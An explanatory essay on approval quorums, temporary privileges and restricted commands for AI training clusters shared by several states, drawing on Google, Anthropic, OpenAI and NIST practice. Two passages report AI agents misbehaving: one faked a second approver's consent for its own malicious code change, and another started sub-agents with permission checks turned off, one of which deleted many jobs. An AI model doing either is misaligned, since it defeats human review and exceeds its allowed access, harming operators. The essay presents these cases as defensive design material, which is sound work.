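# Multi-party authorization and break-glass access on shared AI training clusters

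## Who controls a training cluster, and what changes when states share it

A training cluster is a large group of computers used together, often for weeks or months, to produce an AI model. Anyone with administrator rights over its machines, software or job queue can read, change or stop that work. Large companies limit those rights. One such limit is multi-party authorization, which requires at least one authorized person other than the requester to approve an action before it proceeds. Such controls sometimes fail or take too long in an emergency, so companies also keep break-glass access, a way to bypass normal authorization. Staff should use it rarely and openly, with a review afterwards.

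The published practice comes from single companies. Access is harder to control on a cluster shared by several states, some of them rivals, because no state should be able to act alone, even in an emergency. Applying company practice to a shared cluster therefore relies on design reasoning rather than reported experience.

### The parts of a cluster

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides an AI data centre into four zones. The computing zone holds the accelerators (chips such as GPUs that do the arithmetic of training) and the servers that contain them, called host machines. Fast links connect the accelerators within a rack and the racks to one another, so tens of thousands of chips can work on a single job.

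The storage zone holds training data and checkpoints. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training so that the job can resume after a crash. It contains the model's weights, the learned numbers that give the model its abilities. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's permission.

Users and administrators log in through the access zone, which also handles large file transfers in and out of the cluster. The management zone contains the scheduler that assigns jobs to machines, the identity system that records who may do what, and the tools that configure everything else. The control plane is the software that schedules jobs, issues credentials and configures machines.

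Each server contains a small separate computer, the baseboard management controller, which administrators reach over a dedicated management network. They can use it to cut the server's power, change how it starts up or replace its firmware (the low-level software built into the hardware), whatever the operating system is doing. Firmware changes survive reinstalling the operating system, so anyone who controls this network can bypass most of the checks that run above the firmware.

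### What one administrator can do

Suppose a training run is in its third week and one administrator has root access, including on the storage and scheduling machines. Root access gives full control over a machine, enough to read, change or stop anything running on it.

To copy the model, the administrator finds the newest checkpoint and sends it out through the access zone. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, puts the size of frontier model weights in the terabytes. A connection of ten gigabits per second can transfer two terabytes in about 27 minutes.

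Altering the run takes longer but needs less bandwidth. The administrator edits one software library that the training program loads at start-up. The edit has no effect until the program restarts, but hardware at this scale fails daily and sometimes hourly, as Guo and Tomlinson note, and jobs routinely restart from a checkpoint. The next restart loads the edited library, and from then on the cluster trains a slightly different model, although nobody has launched a new job.

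The easiest thing for the administrator to do is stop the run, either by cancelling the job in the scheduler or by cutting power to some servers over the management network. A single failed machine can bring down a run of several weeks, and real faults are common, so sabotage that looks like a fault is hard to distinguish from one.

A limit on outbound traffic makes the copying slower and easier to notice, but does nothing about the edited library or the power cut. Much of the published work concerns theft, and RAND's report covers only theft. States that share a cluster may worry at least as much about sabotage. A state that is due a copy of the finished model has little reason to steal one, but it might well want to delay a rival's job or plant hidden behaviour in a model that everyone will use.

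Three privileges therefore need separate treatment:

- root access to machines;
- production changes, meaning changes to the software and configuration that the live cluster uses;
- job launches, meaning the right to start a training job.

The items in the list overlap. An administrator with root access on the scheduler's machine can start a job without using the official launch procedure, so an approval rule for jobs provides little protection as long as one person can get root access alone. Access that one person can obtain without anyone else's approval is called unilateral access.

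### How far companies claim to stop insiders

An insider is a person who misuses access that an organization granted. Guo and Tomlinson include employees, contractors and administrators, and add AI agents because agents now act with some autonomy inside the same systems. Outsiders with stolen credentials pose nearly the same problem, because they appear on the cluster as the employee whose credentials they hold.

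The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a small incident from a safety report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential for sending requests to a model. They used it to access models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took model weights or reached the core networks, so we can infer little about administrators from the incident, but it shows that people with modest privileges can go unnoticed for weeks at a company that takes the threat seriously.

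Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) is unusually explicit about how much protection the company claims against people with more than modest privileges. Anthropic aimed to be highly protected against attempts to steal weights by most attackers, including criminal groups, corporate spies and "basic insiders". It placed sophisticated insiders, insiders compromised by a state, and targeted attacks by states out of scope.

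Anthropic defines a "sophisticated" insider by access rather than skill. A basic insider has no access to systems that process model weights, while a sophisticated insider has that access permanently or can request it for a limited time. Every administrator in the example above is therefore a sophisticated insider. Anthropic required a second person's approval for access to weights, but it did not promise that its controls would stop these insiders.

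A year later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version effective July 8) went further and recommended that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access should gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. The controls would restrict employees "up to and including the company's CEO" as well as the most privileged technical staff.

This passage belongs to a set of recommendations for the whole industry and does not describe how Anthropic now runs its clusters. The company states that it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. The passage applies once AI can automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large research teams. It would stop insiders from circumventing a policy on how people may use the models, which is narrower than the administration of a cluster.

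Anthropic's own plans are more modest. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, as updated on October 19, 2026, Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical development work by January 1, 2027, with AI searching them for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. A broad hardening of its systems against attempts to compromise weights or training is due on July 1, 2027. The company considers it plausible that AI could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, so by that estimate the hardening may arrive late. The monitoring is useful, but it works mostly by detection and can't undo the copying of a checkpoint.

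### RAND's security levels and the SL5 draft

RAND's five security levels rank a system by the strongest attacker it could probably withstand, from amateurs at SL1 to the top-priority operations of the most capable states at SL5. SL3 adds insiders and organized cybercrime, and SL4 adds the standard operations of leading state-backed groups.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentator's essay, places frontier AI companies at roughly SL3. This is an outside estimate, so it warrants caution, though it is consistent with what Anthropic left out of scope in 2025. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5, the top of the scale, was not yet achievable and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

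*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, published in March. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips with the right security features and a system for vetting staff, and the target is 2028 or 2029. The measures are meant to protect against an operation comparable to a thousand experts working for years on a budget of up to a billion dollars. Among many other things, the draft requires two people to authorize critical operations on the most sensitive models, and two authorized people to be present at all times in the protected areas.

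They also say they do not know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough, or whether a government has to take part. According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, the SL5 team is now prototyping mock data centres in coordination with frontier companies. The Institute for Security and Technology writes in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice falls short of SL5 and that, on the default path, automated AI research is likely to arrive before SL5 is reached.

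The institute gives the task force's mission as making SL5 available to US laboratories. That is a reasonable aim, but it limits the whole exercise to the case of one organization in one country defending itself against hostile states on the outside.

### How states share computing now

Existing arrangements mostly keep that control structure. One clear example is OpenAI for Countries, a programme in which the company builds AI infrastructure with foreign governments. In its security statement for the programme, OpenAI promised that no individual or entity would gain access to its information systems, intellectual property or models "without our direct approval". It also promised to assess each new model before deployment, since some might carry risks incompatible with certain locations, and to work with the US officials who oversee export controls. The partner country may host the building,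 but the statement gives it no matching veto over the people OpenAI gives access to.

European states share supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a European Union body that pools money from the Union and participating countries to buy them. A host institution runs each machine; the Finnish centre CSC, for instance, operates LUMI in Kajaani for a consortium of European countries. The partners share the cost and the computing time but leave administration to one national institution, which is a sensible way to economize when they trust one another.

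Neither model would reassure a rival state, because a foreign company decides who gets in under the first and a foreign institution holds the administrator rights under the second. Guo and Tomlinson describe a milder form of this problem in commercial data centres, a three-way "trust dilemma" in which users want their data kept private, model owners want their weights kept safe, and the operator has to guard against both groups' code. Commercial customers can at least sue or move to another provider, but a state that has put its money and its most sensitive research into a joint cluster may have neither option. None of these documents describes a training cluster that rival states administer together, so the argument from here on is based on design reasoning.

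### From "no unilateral person" to "no unilateral state"

RAND's analysis of state attackers mostly assumes a foreign state trying to copy weights unnoticed. On a shared cluster, the foreign state already has people inside with valid badges and good reasons to be there. RAND lists "candidate placement", getting one's own person hired by the target, as one way to gain access. In a joint project, every member state would do this openly as part of normal staffing.

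Two-person approval can be weaker when states share a cluster. Within a company, the rule works because two colleagues seldom share a motive for theft, and whoever proposes it risks being reported by the other. The standard NIST text on dual authorization, which Thiergart and colleagues adopt, suggests rotating the duty to reduce the risk of collusion. Rotation helps if collusion depends on trust between two particular people, but not if the same ministry sent both engineers with the same instructions. They would satisfy the two-person rule while serving one interest, and neither would have any reason to fear being reported.

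Any state with two administrators can satisfy the ordinary two-person rule by itself. If three member states each supply four administrators, 18 of the 66 possible pairs come from a single state. If the host state, where the machines are located, supplies eight of the twelve and the others supply two each, 30 pairs do. Even these counts make the rule look stronger than it is, because a state that wants to act alone will choose its pair rather than draw one at random.

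The rule "no unilateral person" therefore has to become "no unilateral state". An approval rule must count the states behind the approvers as well as the approvers themselves, and a set of approvals that meets such a test is a cross-national quorum. The corresponding failure, a single-nation bypass, is any route by which people answering to one state can together obtain access that the rules reserve for several. This standard is demanding because it includes physical routes. For example, the host state's guards may be able to walk up to the machines even if the approval screen works perfectly.

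Allies that agree to build a cluster together may already trust one another enough to share it. Anthropic's 2026 policy makes a comparable allowance, under which actors bound by a credible safety regime need not count as threats to each other's weights. Rivals need access controls first, because those controls are a large part of what could make such a regime credible.

Better vetting is no substitute either. A government clearance can help a company trust an employee, which is why the SL5 paper raises the question of whether clearances are needed. On a cluster shared by rival states, a clearance from one state is partly evidence of loyalty to that state, which is what the other worries about. Nationality doesn't settle whom a person answers to, either. An engineer may have an employer or family in another country, and RAND lists bribery and extortion as attack routes. A cross-national quorum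 can count only the affiliations that the project knows about.

The stricter rule, which requires approval from every member state, also gives each state a new power to block an action by doing nothing. On an ordinary day this causes delay, but during an intrusion or a failing run it could do much more harm, and the pressure to let someone act alone will be strongest then.

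## How a quorum approves privileged access

Suppose an engineer needs root access to find out why a storage server on a training cluster keeps failing to save checkpoints. With permanent administrator rights, she could just log in. Under multi-party authorization, her login only starts a request, which another person must approve. The value of that approval depends on what the approver gets to see and exactly what the approval covers.

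### From request to grant

In *Design for Least Privilege*, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues describe most of the steps from their experience at Google. The system first checks the engineer's identity, using her credentials and those of her device. Being on the company network gives her no extra access.

She then gives a reason. Software can't do much with a reason like "debugging storage", so Google's engineers favour a structured justification, which refers to a ticket or incident that a program can look up. The program can check that the ticket exists and concerns the server she named. For its more sensitive production services, Google requires the reason to refer to an emergency in progress (Google, 2024).

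Next the software checks the request against a policy. The decision can depend on the command, where the request comes from and facts about the person. Barrett and colleagues list legal jurisdiction as one such fact, and a rule about states on a shared cluster would use facts of that kind. The decision can be yes, no or "maybe", which means yes if a further check succeeds, in this case another person's approval.

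The policy should also determine who may approve a request, since an engineer with bad intentions would pick a friend. The system must also verify that the approver is someone other than the requester. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's analysis of the company's report of that month, describes a case from a UK AI Security Institute evaluation in July 2026. An AI agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project, then used a second account it controlled to fake approval for its own change. A cluster's approval system has the same weakness if it counts accounts instead of people.

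The eligible approvers now receive the request. They should see the exact command, the machine, the ticket, the requester's name and how long the access will last. The requester's summary isn't enough, because a dishonest requester would make the request sound harmless.

An approver answers with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. The signature should cover the whole request, including the machine's name and the expiry time, plus a number that the system never reuses. If somebody changes even one character afterwards, the signature no longer matches. If the signature didn't cover these details, someone could take an approval to restart a service on server 212 and reuse it a week later to run a different command on server 300. Barrett and colleagues describe a similar safeguard for configuration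 changes, in which a separate service signs a time-limited token for each machine, and the machine checks it before accepting the change.

Finally, the server, or a gateway in front of it, verifies the signatures and either runs the command or opens access for a limited time. The log keeps the request, the approvals and the command together. It must be permanent and tamper-resistant, or investigators can't rely on it after an incident.

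### What one approval covers

Suppose the engineer asks to join the group of storage administrators for eight hours. The approver learns that she wants administrator access to the storage servers, but almost nothing about what she will do with it. The same approval would give her the access needed to repair the fault, copy a checkpoint, or tamper with the training software.

If someone asks to restart the checkpoint service on server 212, the approver can judge the request on its merits. The signature covers only that command, and the log entry describes everything that happened. Barrett and colleagues therefore advise building small, specific administrative functions and attaching approvals to them.

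Their case against broad access concerns the record afterwards as much as the approval beforehand. An interactive root session lets its user run any operating system command, so a log entry showing only that a session took place reveals very little about what the user did. Recording the commands is of limited help, because a knowledgeable insider can easily evade many such recordings, and even a complete transcript can be hard to review. Google keeps full transcripts of the emergency sessions it still permits, but acknowledges that this detection is reactive and open to evasion.

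A narrow command can still do harm. "Install this configuration file" is one command, but the file may be thousands of lines long. Barrett and colleagues allow for an attacker who carefully builds a change that passes review. Narrow commands help a lot by reducing how much the approver has to understand, but somebody still has to read the file.

Engineers can't foresee every repair, so broad approvals remain useful for rare problems that no specific function handles. Google has removed direct command-line access to production machines for most staff. They instead use intermediary services, called safe proxies, that run only permitted commands and require another person's approval for risky ones. A few teams that work on low-level infrastructure keep command-line access, but they also need someone else's authorization. The one exception is when the access system has locked everyone out.

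Not every action needs such strict approval. Barrett and colleagues suggest grading data as public, sensitive or highly sensitive and setting controls to match. In their example, though, "infrastructure access" counts as high risk whatever the data's grade. It covers the ability to bypass normal controls, for instance by reducing logging or logging in to a machine directly. Root access to a server that holds only public data would still need strict approval, because an intruder can use that server to reach other servers.

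### A second person and a second device

An attacker can defeat multi-party authorization without any staff member's cooperation by breaking into two employees' workstations, submitting a request from one and approving it from the other. In a large organization, everyone tends to use the same type of centrally managed workstation, so an attacker who can break into one can probably break into several.

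For very risky operations, Google requires the person who made the request to confirm it on a separate, hardened phone, which Barrett and colleagues call three-factor authorization. The production service that receives the request waits for a signed message from a confirmation service. The confirmation service shows the request on the phone and signs only after the requester acknowledges it. Malicious software on the workstation can therefore submit a request but can't confirm it on the phone.

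An older solution is to give each person a second workstation reserved for sensitive work. Google's engineers found this expensive and hard to sustain, partly because management loses interest once the problem is no longer fresh. People accept restrictions on a phone more readily.

Phone confirmation does not stop a malicious insider, who will confirm their own request. Approval by a second person protects against both a malicious insider and the takeover of a single workstation. Barrett and colleagues recommend combining the two for the riskiest operations, with the requester confirming on the phone and a colleague approving through an ordinary web page.

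On a cluster shared by rival states, uniform equipment is also a political risk. If the host institution issues and manages every approver's laptop and phone, whoever runs that equipment could in principle forge the consent of all the member states at once. One nation could then bypass the quorum, whatever approvals the policy requires. This reasoning suggests that each state's approvers should sign on devices their own state manages, with keys that never leave those devices. The drawback is that the cluster has to accept signatures from equipment it can't inspect.

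### What Anthropic and OpenAI require

In July 2023, Anthropic recommended that other AI developers require a second person to approve access to critical systems. Its *Frontier Model Security* describes a design in which nobody has permanent access to these systems, and anyone who needs access asks a coworker for it, with a business reason and a time limit. Anthropic thought even small AI labs could do this.

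By May 2025 Anthropic had put multi-party authorization in place for access to its own model weights. An employee authenticates with a physical security key, gives a justification and obtains authorization from a second party at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. The timing is a strength because the approver can ask about current circumstances, which a manager who approved a role a year earlier could not do.

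Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) extends the description to "other sensitive resources" and lists second-employee approval among ten notable controls. Several others add checks on the requester. Only approved, Anthropic-managed devices can log in to systems that contain weights, and privileged cloud accounts must reauthenticate every hour. Operations on sensitive resources fail if they come from an unapproved network location, even with valid credentials.

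The company still placed sophisticated insiders out of scope, including the people who go through two-party control. It said that defending against them would require more security investment than it had made. This is consistent with using two-party control, because an approval step can make theft by insiders harder without making it hard enough for a company to claim it can stop them.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* still lists two-party approval among its ten controls and still leaves sophisticated insiders out of scope. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the controls without saying which, and in February it had redacted a note on two-party approval. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many exceptions the approval rule has.

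The same commentary describes an incident more relevant to shared clusters. An Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this. New controls would very likely have prevented the bypass. The damage did not require reading any weights, so a cluster that requires second-person approval only for weights leaves its jobs exposed.

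OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes AccessManager, a service that sent each access request to the approvers named in the policy for that resource. Access to storage that held model weights required multi-party approval, and the grant expired unless someone renewed it. OpenAI had also built GPT-4 into the service to suggest narrow roles to people who might otherwise ask for broad ones, with humans checking the suggestions. Engineers also needed multi-party approval to merge code into the branch from which OpenAI deployed its infrastructure.

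Both companies describe approvals that open a resource for a period, which is closer to the eight-hour group membership than to the single restart command. Google goes further, describing approvals for individual commands. OpenAI gave part of the reason when it wrote that research needs rapid infrastructure changes and that exceptions, with compensating controls, are sometimes vital. Researchers on a shared training cluster would create the same pressure.

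### The NIST control and the SL5 custodian

The US standard for this practice is control AC-3(2), "Dual Authorization", in NIST's catalogue of security controls. As Thiergart and colleagues quote it, the control requires an organization to enforce dual authorization for privileged commands or other actions that the organization defines. Two authorized individuals must approve an action before it proceeds. NIST also warns organizations to consider the risk of this rule when public or environmental safety requires an immediate response.

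The control lets an organization choose which commands to protect, so protecting a single command would be enough to comply. Thiergart and colleagues give some guidance on this choice for SL5, emphasizing operations that involve the most sensitive models or the cryptographic keys protecting them. They also require that at least one of the two people involved in any operation on weights be a custodian, someone cleared at the highest of the draft's five vetting levels. Custodians undergo verified interviews and intensive monitoring.

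For enforcement, they accept either an approval workflow or "split knowledge", in which several people each hold part of a cryptographic key. An approval workflow is software, and an administrator who controls that software may be able to skip it. When the key is split, encrypted weights stay unreadable until enough holders contribute their parts, whatever the software does. A split key works well for opening stored weights but doesn't help with stopping a job or restarting a server.

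The custodian condition also causes a problem when several states are involved, because if only the host state can clear custodians, it can block every operation on weights by withholding custodians. Each member state would need its own, and the states would have to agree on how to vet them. Still, the draft usefully suggests that a quorum can depend on *who* the approvers are as well as how many there are. In a cross-national quorum, it also depends on which states they answer to.

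### Counting states as well as people

Let S be the set of people who consent to an action, including the person who requests it. The cluster allows the action only if both of these conditions hold:

- |S| ≥ k, meaning that at least k people consent;
- the people in S represent at least m different member states.

The ordinary two-person rule has k = 2 and m = 1. The company systems above count only people, so everything that follows from the second condition is design reasoning.

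Take three states, A, B and C, and set k = 3. A1 stands for the first administrator from state A, and so on.

| Who consents | States represented | Result with m = 2 | Result with m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, A3 | 1 | fails | fails |
| A1, B1 | 2 | fails, too few people | fails |
| A1, A2, B1 | 2 | passes | fails |
| A1, B1, C1 | 3 | passes | passes |

With m = 2, no state can approve access alone, but any two can do so without the third. For example, A and B could approve root access to the servers running C's job. Setting m = 3 prevents this but gives every state a veto.

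A state with n administrators of its own needs the consent of at least m − 1 outsiders, or k − n if that is larger. With k = 3 and m = 2, a state with four administrators has to persuade, bribe or deceive only one foreign administrator. Raising k to five doesn't change this. A higher k protects against small groups of individuals, but only a higher m adds protection against a government with many administrators.

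Raising m protects against larger coalitions but tolerates fewer absences. To stop a coalition of c states, m must be greater than c. For a quorum to remain possible when u of the N member states refuse or can't respond, m must be at most N − u. With three states, m = 2 stops one state from acting alone and tolerates one absence, while m = 3 stops two states from acting together but tolerates no absences. With five states, m = 3 stops any two from acting together and still works if two are absent, provided the remaining three have enough administrators to reach k.

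One compromise for three states is to keep m = 2 but require S to include someone from every state whose job the action affects. A1, A2 and B1 could then repair a server running A's job, but not one running C's. C gains a veto only over actions that affect its own work, but it could use that veto to protect a job that the other two have good reason to stop. An action on a joint training run affects all three states, so in that case the condition is equivalent to m = 3.

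The states could also set different numbers for different commands. Checking a server's load might need no approval, restarting a failed server might need two people from anywhere, and opening a root session on the storage machines might need k = 3 and m = 2. Narrow commands make this possible. If staff can only request full administrator access, every routine repair needs the strictest quorum, and they will soon press for a looser one.

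Some people have ties to more than one state, such as an engineer who works for B but is a citizen of A. If she always counts for B, then A1, A2 and the engineer appear to represent two states, although all three may answer to A. A cautious rule would count the smallest number of states such that everyone in S has ties to at least one of them. Under this rule, A1, A2 and the engineer represent one state and fail, while A1, B1 and the engineer represent two and pass.

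### Who may change the numbers

These safeguards fail if two states can rewrite the rule. Suppose changes to the policy need only k = 3 and m = 2. A and B could remove C's administrators from the list of approvers and run the cluster without C. With B's help, A could reduce m to 1 and then no longer need B's approval either. Someone could also change A3's recorded state from A to B, without changing k or m, and A1, A2 and A3 would then satisfy the rule.

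Barrett and colleagues expect the authorization policy to become one of the most security-sensitive parts of a system's configuration. They recommend a shared framework that lets engineers add multi-party approval to actions across many services with a single configuration change. This is very convenient for one company, but it also means that a single change can remove the approvals.

Any change to k, m or anyone's recorded affiliation should therefore need every member state's consent, even if it looks like an improvement. The rules for changing the list of approvers can be more flexible. A state should be able to remove its own approver immediately, without asking, for example if someone steals a signing key. Removing a person can't give anyone new access. At worst, the state makes itself unavailable, which it could do anyway by not answering.

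If the states agree in advance how many approvers each may have, each can appoint its own, but the others should have time to object to new appointments, because B might nominate someone whom A in fact controls, which would give A its foreign vote. No state should be able to remove another's approvers.

Requiring unanimity to change the rules lets a state that has fallen out with the others block any change indefinitely, so the founding agreement would have to specify what happens to a state's approvers when it leaves.

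### Approvers who cannot refuse

Even when people and states are counted correctly, a quorum works only if each person is free to say no. Barrett and colleagues give the example of an engineer who has to decide on a suspicious request from a manager, or from someone standing over the desk. They consider an approval system of little value unless both its technology and the social setting allow refusal.

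An approver can escalate a request to a security or investigations team after approving it, which lets a junior engineer report a concern without confronting the requester. Independent reviewers can also audit all approvals of a certain type, or a percentage of them, so everyone knows that an improper request may be discovered even if the approver doesn't report it.

The share of approvals that reviewers audit makes a large difference. If they check a random fifth and recognize every bad approval they check, a single bad approval still has an 80 percent chance of escaping review. The chance that ten bad approvals all escape is about 11 percent. Sampling is therefore useful for catching people who repeatedly approve bad requests, but it will often miss a single approval that does serious harm. Google avoids this problem for its most critical services, where grants are so rare that a security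 team audits every one.

When the parties are states, an approver may come under pressure from her own government. B could instruct its engineer to approve whatever A asks for this month, as part of a bargain over something else. Reporting this to B's security team would be pointless, so she needs a way to reach reviewers from the other states. The auditors of any approval should also include people from a state that took no part in it. When m = 3, every state takes part, so the best substitute is a review team drawn from all of them. Even so, no quorum can ensure that approvers understand what they sign, or that they won't collude or refuse for strategic advantage.

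Both remedies also come too late to bring back copied weights. For the few actions that nobody can undo, a shared cluster could add a waiting period between the last approval and the grant, during which any approver may withdraw their approval without giving a reason. This would delay access by some hours each time, which is tolerable for a planned transfer of weights but may not be in an emergency.

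## Temporary privileges and restricted commands

A quorum restrains only people who need approval to get access. An administrator with a standing privilege, an access right she holds permanently whether or not she currently needs it, can log in to a storage server without any approver receiving a request. Suppose three states agree on k = 3 and m = 2 for root access but leave a dozen old administrator accounts unchanged. Each of those accounts lets the state behind it bypass the quorum alone.

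Standing privileges also make accidents more likely. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019), a talk about Google's production systems, assumes that each service needs 14 engineers with potentially dangerous access. If each engineer has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a major outage by mistake, the chance of at least one such outage is about 1.4 percent for one service and more than 75 percent for 100 services with 1,400 engineers. These inputs are illustrative, but the same arithmetic applies to stolen credentials, and every state that joins a shared cluster adds administrators.

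OpenAI is still removing standing privileges. In August 2026, after a security incident involving its models, the company reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had reconfigured its research environment to "reduce standing privileges", among other changes. Its job advertisement *Engineering Manager, Identity and Access Platform* says the new manager will work to replace "broad standing privilege" with access graded by risk.

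### Eligible members instead of permanent ones

The alternative is just-in-time privilege, an access right that a person receives on request, for a stated purpose and a limited time. Google calls its version access on demand. It builds on production roles, the identities under which programs run. A member of a role can read, change or delete the role's data and run code with its authority.

Under access on demand, an engineer is only an eligible member, which gives her none of these powers. When she needs them, she requests membership. If approved, she becomes a member for a limited time, which Google describes as typically less than a day, and her membership then expires automatically.

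Automatic removal is useful because organizations find it easier to grant rights than to take them back. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (Bistolfi, Georgescu and Hodson, 2025), a vendor's white paper, cites a breach at Microsoft in which the attackers got in through an old test account that had accumulated elevated privileges. Expiry can suit lesser rights too. *JIT Groups, or what's next for the JIT Access project* (2024) describes groups in which administrative membership might last an hour and other memberships weeks or months, but all of them end unless someone extends them.

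Suppose an engineer needs root access twice a month, for four hours each time. If she has a standing privilege, someone who steals her credentials can use it during all 8,760 hours of the year. With temporary grants, the thief can use it during only 96 hours, about one percent of the year, and at any other time has to get a request past an approver. The benefit is much smaller if the engineer herself is working for a hostile state, since she chooses when to ask. In that case the approval is the main protection, and the time limit only stops one approval from giving her permanent access.

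Temporary access can still amount to a standing privilege for one state. Barrett and colleagues mention scheduled grants, such as access for whoever is on call. On a shared cluster, such a grant would give A unilateral access throughout any shift staffed by its engineers. On-call engineers should therefore be eligible to request access, but should not receive it automatically.

Service accounts, which are identities for programs, create another gap. Google Cloud's *Temporary elevated access* warns that a user with permission to create credentials for a privileged service account can use that account to elevate their own access at any time. An audit limited to people with root access would miss this user.

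Google Cloud also suggests letting service accounts or AI agents approve requests by checking that a valid ticket exists. This saves time within one company, but on a shared cluster, anyone who can write a ticket or reconfigure the agent would effectively control the approval. An automated approver should therefore not count as a person or a state in the quorum.

### What expiry ends and what it leaves behind

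Removing someone from a group doesn't necessarily disconnect them. According to NIST guidance reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(8) Revocation Of Access Authorizations*, a removed member may keep access until they next try to open the resource. A developer on a Trusted Firmware mailing list said that an encrypted connection also stays up after its certificate expires unless the application takes action, though some network gateways limit a connection to the life of its certificate.

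An engineer whose grant ends at five o'clock could still be typing commands into a root session at midnight, so the cluster has to close her sessions when the grant expires. It also has to stop any background programs she started with the temporary privilege, because they can keep running after she disconnects.

Copied credentials are a separate problem. Logging in often produces a temporary credential, data that programs present to servers in place of a password, and anyone who copies it may be able to use it elsewhere. If the credential only proves who the engineer is and the server checks her current rights at each request, the copy becomes useless when her membership ends. But if the credential itself carries the rights, it can keep working until it expires. A user of Amazon's cloud reported this problem in AWS re:Post's *Temp credentials still valid despite deleted the S3 Access Grant*.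 Someone replied that even a policy written to revoke sessions using such credentials can take a few minutes to spread across the cloud.

The usual remedy is to make credentials short-lived. Google's user access tokens last an hour, according to *All access tokens aren't created equal* (2023), and an administrator can revoke one earlier, which typically takes effect within seconds. For logins to machines, Google recommends short-lived certificates, which often expire before a list of revoked ones reaches the machine. A credential that carries rights should expire no later than the grant behind it. Otherwise, an hour-long credential issued one minute before a grant ends would outlast it by 59 minutes. An engineer who finishes early can also give up access immediately, as Google Cloud's *Withdraw grants* describes.

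Expiry doesn't undo what someone did with temporary access. For example, an extra account they created would still exist after the grant ended. Google warns that a person with command-line access to a production service could change a running task, steal credentials or use them to gain lasting access.

Time limits also do little to prevent copying. At ten gigabits per second, a user could copy a two-terabyte model about 18 times during an eight-hour grant. A cap on outbound traffic makes the time limit much more useful. At 100 megabits per second, one copy takes about 44 hours, so only 18 percent of it could leave in eight hours. Anthropic had preliminary controls of this kind in 2025 and expected to lower the limits until stealing weights before detection became very difficult. Six eight-hour grants would still allow a full copy under the 100-megabit cap, so a shared cluster should add up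 outbound traffic across all grants to one state's staff.

### How Google replaced shell access

Limiting a root session to an hour doesn't restrict what an administrator can do during it, so Google also reduced what administrators can do once they have access. Administrators usually reach a remote machine through SSH, a tool that opens a shell (a command line) on that machine. Most of Google's staff stopped needing shell access when the company built Borg, its cluster management system. Engineers still used it for debugging and for teaching how the underlying systems work, and they wanted it in case a disaster disabled better tools.

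Google began with central monitoring and access control. *Announcing HIBA* (2021) introduced a system that decides whether an authenticated user may log in to a particular machine by comparing authorization data in the user's certificate with data in the machine's certificate. Both the machine and a central gateway log each attempt, and detection software examines the commands. Administrators still had shell access at this stage, but Google could see who used it and enforce common rules.

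Google then replaced shells with narrow interfaces, each with a small number of functions for a known task. It did this for teams that always ran the same few commands from their written instructions, or that only needed to read data in a predictable format. Google prefers this option because it is the safest and easiest to audit.

Some teams can't predict which commands they will need, so Google gives them safe proxies. Google describes one example, the Tool Proxy, which handles a request to stop a job as follows:

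1. The engineer types her usual command with the proxy's name and address in front.
2. The proxy logs the request and checks that she belongs to a group whose members may run the command.
3. Because the command is sensitive, the proxy waits for approval from someone in a second group, the administrators' leads.
4. The proxy runs the command and returns the output to her.

The servers reject direct administrative connections except in emergencies, so engineers can't normally bypass the proxy. The proxy acts on the engineer's behalf and has no high privileges of its own, which limits what an intruder would gain by taking it over.

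How much a safe proxy restricts people depends on its policy. Google's sample policy allows any Borg tool command, with any parameters, once a lead approves. A stricter policy can inspect each command's arguments and limit how often it runs. The sample also includes a test that pairs a command with the expected decision, which helps engineers notice when an edit changes that decision by mistake.

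Only a few teams still have shells, with approval for each session, because their hardest problems are poorly suited to a proxy. For difficult repairs, Barrett and colleagues suggest further restrictions, such as letting the administrator connect only to the relevant machines, and only from a computer without internet access.

In *How Google SREs Modify Production Resources Securely & Safely*, Beekley and Bird (2022) describe this practice on their own team of site reliability engineers, who keep Google's services running. The team uses automation first, then guided tools, then individual commands that a colleague has approved, with direct emergency access as the last resort. Each approval works only once. After the team began enforcing this order in 2022, its use of individually approved commands fell by half from the year before. This is one team's experience, but it suggests that many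 manual commands were avoidable.

SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Google disabled shell access on the accelerator servers behind Private AI Compute, which runs finished models for Pixel phones. Training clusters are harder to restrict this way because researchers keep changing the software. Even for services that run finished models, Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes strong limits on privileged access as hard to enforce, since administrators can generally open remote shells during severe incidents.

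### The estimate of preventable outages

Under Google's wider programme, Zero Touch Production, every production change must be made by automation, checked in advance by software, or made by a person through an audited emergency mechanism. Czapiński and Wolafka estimated that the programme could have prevented or mitigated about 13 percent of the outages in scope. For this estimate, Google's engineers set criteria for classifying outages, applied them to a sample of postmortems (written reviews of past outages) and extrapolated to all postmortems. Czapiński and Wolafka also said that the savings were significantly higher than the cost of adopting the programme, but gave no amounts.

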